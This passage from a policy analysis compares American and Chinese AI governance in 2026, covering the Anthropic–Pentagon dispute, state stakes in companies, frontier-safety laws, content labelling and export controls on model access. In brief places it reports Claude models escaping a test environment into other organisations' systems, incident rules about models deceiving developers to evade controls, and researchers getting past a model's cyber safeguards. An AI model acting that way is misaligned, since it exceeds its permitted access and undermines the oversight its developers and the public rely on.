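By September, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to suppliers other than Anthropic, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). A presidential memo in June also barred all vendors from disabling, degrading or modifying a model that troops depend on without the government's approval, which made part of the dispute with Anthropic a rule for the whole industry. That month, the government also used separate powers over who may use the most capable AI to order Anthropic to suspend two models.

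### What it costs to say no

Anthropic did say no, and the Pentagon never got the clause from it. Whether other companies could afford to do the same depends on the penalty and on the courts. Suppose that refusing costs a company L a month, that a court removes the penalty after m months with probability q, and that the penalty otherwise lasts T months. The expected cost is

L × [qm + (1 − q)T]

If L were $100 million a month and T were 36 months, both invented values, refusing would cost $3.6 billion with no court to turn to. An even chance of winning in court after a year would lower the expected cost to $2.4 billion, and an even chance of winning after one month would lower it to $1.85 billion. Courts can therefore roughly halve the cost of refusing. Anthropic had many other customers, but a company that earns most of its money from the Pentagon might be bankrupt long before a ruling.

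The best-documented Chinese case of a technology company defying officials is Didi, the country's largest ride-hailing firm. In 2021 the CAC suggested that Didi postpone its share sale in New York and check its data security, according to the *Wall Street Journal*. Didi went ahead on 30 June and raised $4.4 billion. Two days later the CAC opened an investigation and stopped Didi from registering new users, and within the week it ordered app stores to remove the company's apps. Didi left the New York exchange in June 2022. In July the CAC fined it 8.03 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. Didi thanked the regulator for its guidance and did not sue. It could not register new users again until January 2023.

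Didi was pursuing money rather than defending a principle, and the CAC's findings included the illegal collection of 107 million items of passengers' facial data, which any privacy regulator might punish. Didi had also ignored a private suggestion, whereas Anthropic rejected a written demand. Both governments nevertheless retaliated within days, and both imposed penalties that went well beyond the original disagreement.

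The CAC spoke only of data and national security, while Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "arrogance" and ideology on social media. Judge Lin used those posts as evidence of retaliation. An American official who learned from the case would keep quiet about his motives, which would make it harder for the next company to win.

Others in the industry also spoke up. In September 2025, Milhaupt and Zhang described corporate America as silent and apparently cowed. Six months later, TechNet and three other industry associations filed a brief on Anthropic's side, as did employees of OpenAI and Google in their personal capacities. But on the evening Trump announced the ban, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The government can usually get what it wants despite one company's refusal, as long as a competitor will take the contract.

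### Is this state capitalism?

People who see convergence argue that Washington now takes shares in companies, demands a cut of sales and punishes companies that defy it, much as Beijing does. Pearson, Rithmire and Tsai offered an explanation in a 2022 article, arguing that foreign governments began to screen investment and protect their own technology once they suspected that any Chinese company might act for the Party. The MP Materials deal fits this explanation well, since it followed a Chinese export restriction and reduced dependence on Chinese supplies, but the U.S. Steel case fits it poorly because the buyer came from Japan, an ally.

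Milhaupt and Zhang reject the comparison's usual conclusion that America must become more like China to compete. They consider law crucial to American capitalism and think the new deals have a weak legal basis. In the U.S. Steel case, the government used a committee that reviews foreign takeovers for security risks, but some of its conditions protected salaries and the location of the headquarters. They suspect the real aim was to please the steelworkers' union.

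Others see little new in the government's stake in Intel. Washington ran the railways in the First World War and paid for aluminium and rubber plants in the Second. In 2009 it held about 61% of General Motors, after officials pushed out the chief executive. These are precedents for the size of the intervention, but the government sold most of the war plants afterwards and the last of its GM shares in 2013. Congress also voted for the 2008 rescue fund that paid for the GM stake. Intel was losing money in 2025 but was not about to collapse, and the government has set no date for selling its shares.

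The Chinese government owns far more company equity than the American government does. It valued its equity in non-financial state companies at about 102 trillion yuan, or roughly $14 trillion, at the end of 2023. The American government's $10.5 billion of purchases is less than a thousandth of that. If convergence is measured by how much a government owns, the United States has moved only very slightly toward China, and the stakes it took in earlier crises were far larger relative to the economy.

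Appointments give the convergence argument a little more support. The Party chooses the heads of the biggest state companies and has a director on some private boards, while Washington can name one director at U.S. Steel and none at Intel. But President Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign, and he had no statute or bailout to justify the demand, unlike the removal of GM's chief executive.

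Companies in both countries have become less free to leave, whether that means moving abroad or ending a government contract. Beijing tried to bring Manus back after it had moved abroad. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which is how a commercial disagreement normally ends, but Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every defence contractor. Wartime purchasing and the 2009 rescues offer little precedent for Hegseth's attempt. However, American companies can still choose not to sell to the military, and Anthropic's staff remained free to travel.

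The two countries still differ most in litigation, but a lack of lawsuits can have several causes. Intel has little reason to sue over a deal it signed, and taxpayers generally have no right to. After the US government took about 80% of the insurer AIG in the 2008 crisis, a large shareholder sued. A judge ruled in 2015 that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the shares, but an appeals court threw the case out because the claim belonged to AIG itself. The government can therefore acquire stakes on doubtful legal grounds for years if each company agrees, and companies are more likely to agree when refusing would hurt them.

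That makes the rehearing in Washington important even for companies that have never sold anything to the Pentagon. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him return them within two months. Unlike Truman, Hegseth has a statute to rely on, and if the September ruling stands, a future secretary could use that statute against a company just for turning down a contract term.

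## Safety rules for AI products and developers

Most AI companies have no Pentagon contract or government shareholder, and deal with the state mainly through industry-wide rules. Officials in both countries describe many of these as safety rules, but "safety" covers two aims. Content control means restricting what a model may say. Protection against accidents and misuse means preventing harm caused by a model's own failure or by someone using it to attack others. China's binding rules began with content control, while the strictest American rules for developers deal with accidents and misuse.

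### Filing a service before launch

China's algorithm rules, in force since March 2022, require companies whose services could sway public opinion to file with the Cyberspace Administration of China within ten working days of launch. The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm, and includes the company's own risk assessment. The generative AI measures of August 2023 extended this requirement to chatbots and added a security assessment, which in practice a company must pass before releasing a chatbot to the public. By the end of March 2025, 346 generative AI services had completed the process.

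In 2024 the standards committee TC260 set numerical thresholds for the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The company also needs 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The 5% limit stops a company from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The questions the model should answer cover China's political system, history and national heroes, so it has to give acceptable answers about politics.

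The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group includes subversion, separatism, terrorism and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and unreliable answers in specialised uses. The standard also includes a one-sentence instruction to companies to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make weapons, but no test score depends on it.

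Newer testing work still mixes the two aims. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, described an MIIT research centre's plan for a benchmark that also covers 31 risks in five categories. The benchmark lists content safety alongside robustness and privacy, and will test resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts that bypass a model's safeguards. That test could serve either aim, because the same technique can extract a banned political opinion or instructions for a nerve agent.

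The original algorithm rules set fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), a trivial amount for a company like Alibaba. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) when a company lets banned content spread with especially serious results. The CAC can also take a service offline, which companies have more reason to fear than the fines.

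No American government requires companies to file a chatbot with regulators before launch. New York will come closest in January 2027, when large frontier developers must start filing disclosure statements and renewing them every two years, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But these statements cover the developer, whereas a Chinese filing covers a particular service.

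### Companion chatbots and children

Some chatbots play a friend, a lover or a dead relative, and American families have sued the companies that make them after teenagers who used them heavily died by suicide. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. New York has had a similar law since November 2025.

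The CAC published draft rules on AI that imitates human personalities in December 2025, and the final rules took effect in July 2026. The draft called for a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and for a human to take over when a user threatens suicide. The final rules forbid companies from offering minors a virtual partner or relative. They also ban content that endangers national security, so companies must censor political content as well as protect young users.

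The GUARD Act, a bill in Congress, would ban AI companions for minors and require age checks. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it without opposition in the spring of 2026, but the full Senate had not scheduled a vote by early May, according to PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026).

American officials can also act without any AI law. In October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under older statutes against unfair and deceptive business practices. They allege that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe while speeding up its safety testing, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. Unless a judge orders otherwise, OpenAI can contest the claims in court before it has to change its product, whereas the CAC can order a company to change its product before any court hears the case.

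### Developers' plans for severe risks

California passed the first American law on severe risks from frontier models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

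According to the think tank Brookings, the framework must also describe how the company protects unreleased model weights, and the company must review the framework every year. Before releasing a model, the company must publish the results of its risk assessments. The state can't block the release, but ZwillGen explains that it can fine a company up to $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the threshold.

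Under California's SB 53, a developer writes its own safety framework, and the state can penalize the developer for breaking it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that its framework promised. OpenAI denied breaking the framework and called the wording ambiguous. Such disputes give developers a reason to promise little. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes SB 53 as the successor to a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut a model down.

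New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It imposes similar duties but also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services write further rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The state can therefore tighten vague promises without passing another law. Developers pay for the office. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and notes that private citizens can't sue under the act. An early version required outside audits, but legislators removed that requirement.

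Outside audits returned in voluntary form on 29 September 2026, when Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an external auditor examines the controls again. An independent board committee receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

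The accord had no dates until the White House published some on 3 December. By 31 December, each company is due to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

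Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, notes that the signatories already followed several of its practices, so it may change less than the ceremony suggested. But it does call for companies to prevent accidents like the four Anthropic had reported, in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

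The pledges could also gain some legal force. If a company tells the public that an independent auditor checks its controls when none does, it is open to the same kind of deception claim that the eight states have brought against OpenAI. Such a claim is possible only if the pledge is public and specific enough to be shown false.

China's nearest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework. The government released the third version on 14 September 2026. Version 1.0, from 2024, covered risks in the technology and its uses, and version 2.0 added side effects such as job losses. In the new version, the government addresses AI agents and robots and asks for closer management of open-source software and supply chains. In an interview published as China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), law professor Wen Yuheng said that the framework is not mandatory but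 that regulators may use it as a benchmark.

A regulator can't fine a company just for ignoring Framework 3.0, but Chinese officials can give companies a practical reason to follow it without waiting for the legislature. TC260's testing standard was also formally only technical guidance, and companies met it because the CAC used it to judge their filings. In the United States, the accord suggests that its measures might eventually become law, but this would require Congress or a state to act.

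In November 2026 China's economic planning agency also described plans for laws on data, computing power and algorithms, and for safety standards that run from development to deployment. According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, the plans partly reflect fear that AI could escape human control. Officials did not release a text or give a starting date. If the standards cover development, they could apply to models that no customer has used yet, which the filing rules don't cover.

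### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer in California has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries from a loss of control over a model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and makes a catastrophe materially more likely. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

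Under rules in force since November 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, or within one hour if they operate critical infrastructure. A leak of a million people's personal details would qualify. The generative AI measures separately require providers that discover illegal content to stop it, correct the model and inform the authorities. Neither duty clearly covers a model that hides its abilities from its developer.

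The Californian law might also not cover the accidents that the White House accord addresses, since a model that accidentally enters another company's server may injure nobody. A July 2026 bill in Congress from Senator Mark Warner would have taken the opposite approach to California's, making government testing of the most advanced models mandatory but leaving incident reporting voluntary, according to Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026).

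### Washington and the states

The binding American duties described so far come from states, and the Trump administration has spent a year trying to remove such laws. The federal government has had little to replace them with since Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies that order as applying mainly to the government, but the order also required developers to share their safety test results. When Trump set up a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026, Warner welcomed it but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026).

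After the Senate rejected a ban on state AI rules, the administration tried other ways to limit them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists three, none of them a statute: an executive order of December 2025, a legislative framework of March 2026 and a Federal Trade Commission proposal of July 2026. The order created a Justice Department team solely to challenge state AI laws, and it put at risk some broadband funding for states with "onerous" ones. In its draft statement, the commission argued that federal law already overrides a law like Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no power to override state laws.

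Colorado's case suggests that lawsuits can help weaken a state AI law even before a court rules. xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, and in May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement. The original law already had opponents in Colorado, so the lawsuits were probably only part of the reason. Trump's threats have worked less well in other states. Associated Press' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging* (2026) found that states were increasingly regulating AI despite his warnings.

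Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have come to leave states more room to regulate. In the summer of 2026, a bipartisan House draft combined duties on catastrophic risk with a three-year bar on state laws about developing models, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would stop states from adding duties for developers in only three areas: risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In November one of its sponsors, Democrat Lori Trahan, called for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws standing. The choice between barring added state duties and setting a federal minimum matters a great deal for SB 53, which overlaps with all three areas.

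The Senate has moved more slowly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would impose a duty of care on developers, let the government block dangerous models, and override state laws. Bipartisan talks had stopped by late September because the parties could not agree on a text, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

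Warner then tried to pass a separate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create an AI Safety Board. He asked for unanimous consent on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected, and one objection is enough to block a request (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Even if each of 100 senators independently had a 99% chance of agreeing, a bill would pass this way only about 37% of the time, so the failure is weak evidence about how much support the board has.

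### The rules side by side

The table shows the rules as of early December 2026. "Binding" in the last column means that at least one state has a rule in force, since no single state represents the whole country.

| Rule | China | US federal government | US states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing before launch | Binding since 2022 for algorithms and 2023 for chatbots; the CAC can take a service offline | Absent | Absent; New York's developer statements start in January 2027 |
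| Labels on AI-made content | Binding for deepfakes since January 2023 and more widely since September 2025; officials can order corrections and platforms close accounts | Voluntary; company pledges from 2023 | Binding in California since August 2026; $5,000 per violation per day |
| Companion chatbots and minors | Binding since July 2026; the CAC can order changes | Absent; GUARD Act not passed | Binding in New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026; state penalties or private lawsuits |
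| Plans for severe risks | Voluntary; Framework 3.0 | Voluntary; White House accord | Binding in California since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |
| Reporting AI incidents | Absent as a general duty; binding for cyberattacks and illegal content | Absent | Binding in California since January 2026; up to $1 million per violation |

The scale used earlier for invented scores can also be applied to these entries, with 2 for binding, 1 for voluntary and 0 for absent. At the end of 2024, neither country had specific rules for companion chatbots or a general duty to report AI incidents, and both had only voluntary plans for severe risks. China had binding rules on filing and labels, while the United States had no filing rule and only voluntary labels. The gaps between the two countries' scores added up to 3 then and add up to 5 now, so by this measure the countries have diverged.

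The total is also 5 if the states are left out, but the increase then comes mainly from Chinese rules on companion chatbots that Washington lacks, rather than from American duties on severe risks and incidents that China lacks. The total depends most on how incident reporting is scored. If cyberattack reports count as AI incident reports in both countries, the total with the states included is 3 at both dates. If they count only for China, the total falls from 5 to 3. Five rules are too few for the totals to be strong evidence, but no consistent way of scoring them here produces convergence.

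### An AI-made video in both systems

The two countries' rules look most alike on labelling. Suppose someone uses an AI tool to make a realistic video of a dam bursting above a city and posts it online.

In China, the company behind an AI video tool must show a visible label for at least two seconds at the start of the video. A sound clip can instead carry the rhythm short-long, short-short, which is Morse code for "AI". The company must also put hidden data in the file, stating that AI made the video and giving the company's name or code and a reference number. A user may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then explain the user's duties and keep a record of who received it for at least six months.

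The person who posts the video must declare that AI made it, and the platform checks the video. If the platform finds the hidden data, it labels the video as AI-made. If it finds no hidden data but the user has declared the video, it labels the video as possibly AI-made. If there is no hidden data or declaration, but the platform's own software detects signs of AI, it labels the video as suspected of being AI-made.

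That last category forces platforms to guess. In a made-up example, suppose that 10,000 videos have no hidden data and no declaration, and that AI made 500 of them. Software that catches 90% of the AI-made videos and wrongly flags 5% of the others would label 450 videos correctly and 475 incorrectly. More than half of the "suspected" labels would be wrong, and one might be on a genuine video of a flood that local officials want people to doubt.

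Enforcement falls heavily on users. In February 2026 the CAC announced action against more than 13,000 accounts over unlabelled AI content. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes the year's tougher enforcement partly to the labelling rules. Police can also detain people for up to ten days for spreading false reports of disasters, whether or not AI was involved.

California's AI Transparency Act covers AI tools with more than a million monthly users. The company behind each tool must put hidden data in images, video and sound, including its name, the system used and the time of creation. It must let users add a visible label, but users don't have to declare anything. It must also offer a free tool that detects its own content without revealing personal information about whoever made it. These duties start in August 2026, after the legislature delayed them from January.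 From January 2027, large platforms must show any hidden data they find, but they don't have to guess the origin of content that has none.

American courts have also thrown out a labelling rule. Another Californian law, from 2024, required a notice on AI-made parodies of election candidates. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody of Kamala Harris, sued. A federal judge observed that a notice of the required size would fill the whole screen of his video, and in 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment. Chinese courts have no power to annul China's 2025 labelling measures.

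The two countries therefore use almost the same tool, but they differ on refusal and purpose. Labels in both California and China inform the viewer, but Chinese labels also help officials trace rumours, especially on platforms that already record their users' real identities. Anyone can evade either system by filming a screen, which loses the hidden data, or by running an open-weight model that adds no label.

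### Where the similarities came from

Labelling is the best example of a shared technical problem leading to similar rules. People can no longer reliably recognise AI-made video by eye, and hidden data is the easiest way to identify it when the toolmaker cooperates. The European Union, South Korea and India have also adopted labelling rules, though none of them is competing for the best model the way the United States and China are. As the theory about shared technology predicts, governments have chosen similar tools, although Beijing and Sacramento divided the duties differently.

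The chatbot rules look more like copying, but without the drafting history, it seems more likely that California and China chose a similar remedy separately, each aware of news reports in the other country. California's governor signed SB 243 in October 2025, and two months later the CAC published its draft, which also uses timed reminders. But China has limited children's hours on online games since 2019, so the CAC already had a domestic model. Both governments were also reacting to the same kind of product and the same publicity about deaths.

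The clearest copying happened inside the United States. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's governor thought the RAISE Act too vague and agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. That California law had made binding a promise leading developers made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish plans for severe risks. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, made their own safety pledges through an industry association, but Beijing has not yet made them binding. If either country borrowed anything from the other in this field, it was probably these company pledges.

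Other similarities are in name only. Both countries have safety "frameworks", but California can fine a company for breaking the framework it wrote for itself, while China's is a government document that companies can legally ignore. Companies will submit filings to both New York and the CAC, but only the CAC filing includes an exam on national heroes. The word "incident" can refer to a stolen database in China's rules and to a model that deceives its developer in American ones.

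China's planned standards could turn one of these into a real similarity. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) reports that Chinese authorities have written about 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025, so they can produce rules quickly when they want to. The similarity will depend on whether the final text requires developers to plan for a loss of control before deployment, covers models in internal use, and penalizes companies that break their plans. SB 53 already does all three, though Congress could still override it.

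## Government control over who may use the most capable models

Safety rules mostly leave developers free to choose their customers, but export controls limit that choice. For years, American export controls affected AI only through chips. In October 2022 the US government restricted sales to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, along with the machines that make them. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe this as one of two shocks to Chinese developers that autumn, the other being ChatGPT. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to models themselves. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, but it did not cover open-weight models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying,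 that it would rescind the rule. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the Commerce Department argued that the rule "would have stifled American innovation".

The chip controls still matter. The Bank of Finland review *China finds its stride in global artificial intelligence race* (BOFIT, 2026) reports that computing power remained scarce in China in August 2026, partly because Japan and the Netherlands had tightened their own rules on chipmaking equipment. But Washington has made exceptions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* points out that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 gives China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and that companies can get around the limits by renting computing power remotely. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai describe Biden's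 approach as largely defensive and Trump's as more transactional, with Washington now able to trade chips for political alignment.

### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to voluntarily give the government access to models before release. It also provides for classified benchmarks to test what a model can do. Secrecy stops developers from training a model to do well on the tests, but it also keeps them from knowing which abilities the government considers too dangerous.

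Ten days later, on the evening of Friday 12 June, the government moved from requests to a requirement. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The rule applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls this the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

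The letter followed a warning from an American company, reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Its researchers had found a way to access cyber capabilities that Fable's safeguards were meant to block. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a government request to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the weakness narrow and said the test had exposed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

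Outsiders can't tell who was right, because the government did not publish its evidence. It reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, although keeping a dangerous capability from foreigners would have required restricting those too. Defense Secretary Hegseth also celebrated the letter as vindication in his own dispute with the company. Restricting only one company doesn't prove a grudge, however, because officials acting in a hurry on a single report might also have started with one company.

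Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June. His second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could then supply Mythos 5 to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The exemptions did not cover Fable 5, the consumer model. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it.

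Also on 26 June, a different developer made an announcement that may matter more in the long run. It said it had shown its new models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. It called this a "short-term step". No one has reported that the developer received an export control letter. But a competitor had just lost its two best products for a fortnight, so the developer had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion.

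### Does export law cover access to a model?

The Commerce Department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public notice or comment. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, but a letter covering every foreigner in the world was new.

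Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies two legal grounds in the June letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second ground explains why officials might withhold Mythos from a buyer in Moscow, but it does not readily explain why they would withhold it from a law firm's employees in Canada.

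It is also unclear whether the Commerce Department has power over remote access to models at all. A person who uses a model online sends it text and gets text back, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. Commerce said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if it already had that power.

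Rozenshtein nevertheless finds the government's authority plausible. Export law covers information needed to develop or use controlled items, which include some tools for cyberattacks. A model's answer could therefore count as controlled technology if it explained how to build one of these tools. This reasoning supports blocking dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign users, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably stop those answers. The two sides disputed whether the filters could.

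Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's powers under the statute. The 2018 act exempts export decisions from most of the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies, so a challenger has few other arguments. The withdrawal on 30 June is another obstacle because courts often dismiss a case once the government drops the order at issue. If that happens here, no judge will have decided whether the letter was lawful, and a future secretary could send another.

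### China's Announcement No. 48

Chinese officials were discussing their own restrictions by then. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* says that the Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks starting in June 2026. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) took part. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. RANE's *Beijing explores potential export restrictions on advanced AI models* (2026) adds that officials considered making the theft or leak of model technology an offence under the National Security Law.

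The resulting proposal of 16 October was much milder than the harshest options. In Announcement No. 48, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that companies may export only with permission or not at all. Of the 40, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine.

The additions to the catalogue are a draft, but a temporary registration requirement took effect the same day. Before exporting any listed technology, a company must tell the ministry who will receive it, where, for what use and at roughly what price. This applies when a company sells the technology, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign ownership or control, and the ministry can add other cases. It also applies to deals that companies had begun but not finished. The requirement lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect.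 The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final version had appeared by early December.

*China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), from the state newspaper Global Times, describes some of the 14 items that the draft would ban outright, including models trained on the most sensitive state data, agents that serve national defence, and software that uses AI to write and alter malicious code. Another 26 items would need a licence, including AI tools that help find software flaws.

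For large models more generally, the draft has three triggers, and meeting any one is enough:

- training compute of 10²⁶ FLOPs
- two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets
- a place in the global top ten

What a company may do with a restricted model depends on how foreigners get it, as a ministry spokesperson's published answers explain.

| How foreigners get the model | Treatment in the draft |
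|---|---|
| Online, through a website, an app or a connection to their own software | Outside the controls |
| As a lightweight version on their own device | Outside the controls |
| Installed on a customer's servers abroad | Needs a licence |
| Installed on the Chinese developer's own cloud abroad | Can get an automatic licence |
| As a new open release | Automatic licence, usually as soon as the company files |
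| Already published openly | Outside the controls |

The strictest treatment in this table applies to a private installation for one foreign customer, while a developer that publishes the same weights for the whole world gets an automatic licence. This makes little sense if the main aim is to stop misuse, because an open release reaches everyone a licence might exclude, and nobody can recall it.

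The draft makes more sense as industrial policy. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that most Chinese labs publish their weights, and that this attracts users and outside developers, whose work improves the models and attracts more users. By March 2026, people had built over 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A strict licence for open releases would interrupt that process. The draft instead gives Beijing notice of each release and more control over technology that companies would rather sell than publish.

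The system began working quickly. According to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing. Both had therefore finished within six days. But two well-known companies are a poor guide to how officials would treat an unknown start-up with a foreign buyer.

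### Estimating a model's training compute

A developer or regulator can roughly estimate training compute from two numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or piece of a word), and D is the number of tokens in its training data. The 6 comes from two operations per parameter to process each token and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

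Take an invented model with 2.4 trillion parameters. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that it sends each token through only a small part of its network, in this case 80 billion parameters. Its developer trains it on 40 trillion tokens. The estimate is

C ≈ 6 × (80 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOPs

which is less than a fifth of 10²⁶. The model still comes under the draft controls because it has more than two trillion parameters. If it used all of them for every token, the same calculation would give about 5.8 × 10²⁶, nearly six times the compute trigger.

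The formula leaves out later training, such as the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. The invented model's total would reach 10²⁶ only if its later training used more than four times as much compute as the original run.

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, falls well below both numerical triggers. DeepSeek reported that the model has 671 billion parameters, uses 37 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its training therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, a thirtieth of the compute trigger. But Chatbot Arena voters ranked it in the top ten in early 2025, so by that ranking it would have met the third trigger. Newer models have since pushed it far down the table.

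American chip controls help to explain why China might want more than one trigger. The H800, a slowed-down chip that Nvidia sold to China until late 2023, can realistically perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, 20,000 of them would need about 145 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek trained V3 on about 2,000 H800s, which would need nearly four years. Chinese companies short of chips have therefore had good reason to build models that have many parameters but use only a small share of them at a time, and a compute trigger alone could miss some of their best models.

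The ranking trigger would cover such models however they were built, but a company could avoid it by keeping its model off public leaderboards. Rankings also vary by benchmark. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, relays a report that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came first on certain global benchmarks in June. That would put it in the top ten on those benchmarks, but not necessarily on others.

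Biden's 2023 reporting order, the 2025 rule on weights and California's SB 53 also used a threshold of 10²⁶. Only SB 53 still applies, and the June 2026 letter named two models instead of setting a threshold. Beijing has therefore proposed an export test that Washington used and then abandoned.

### The same tool, used differently

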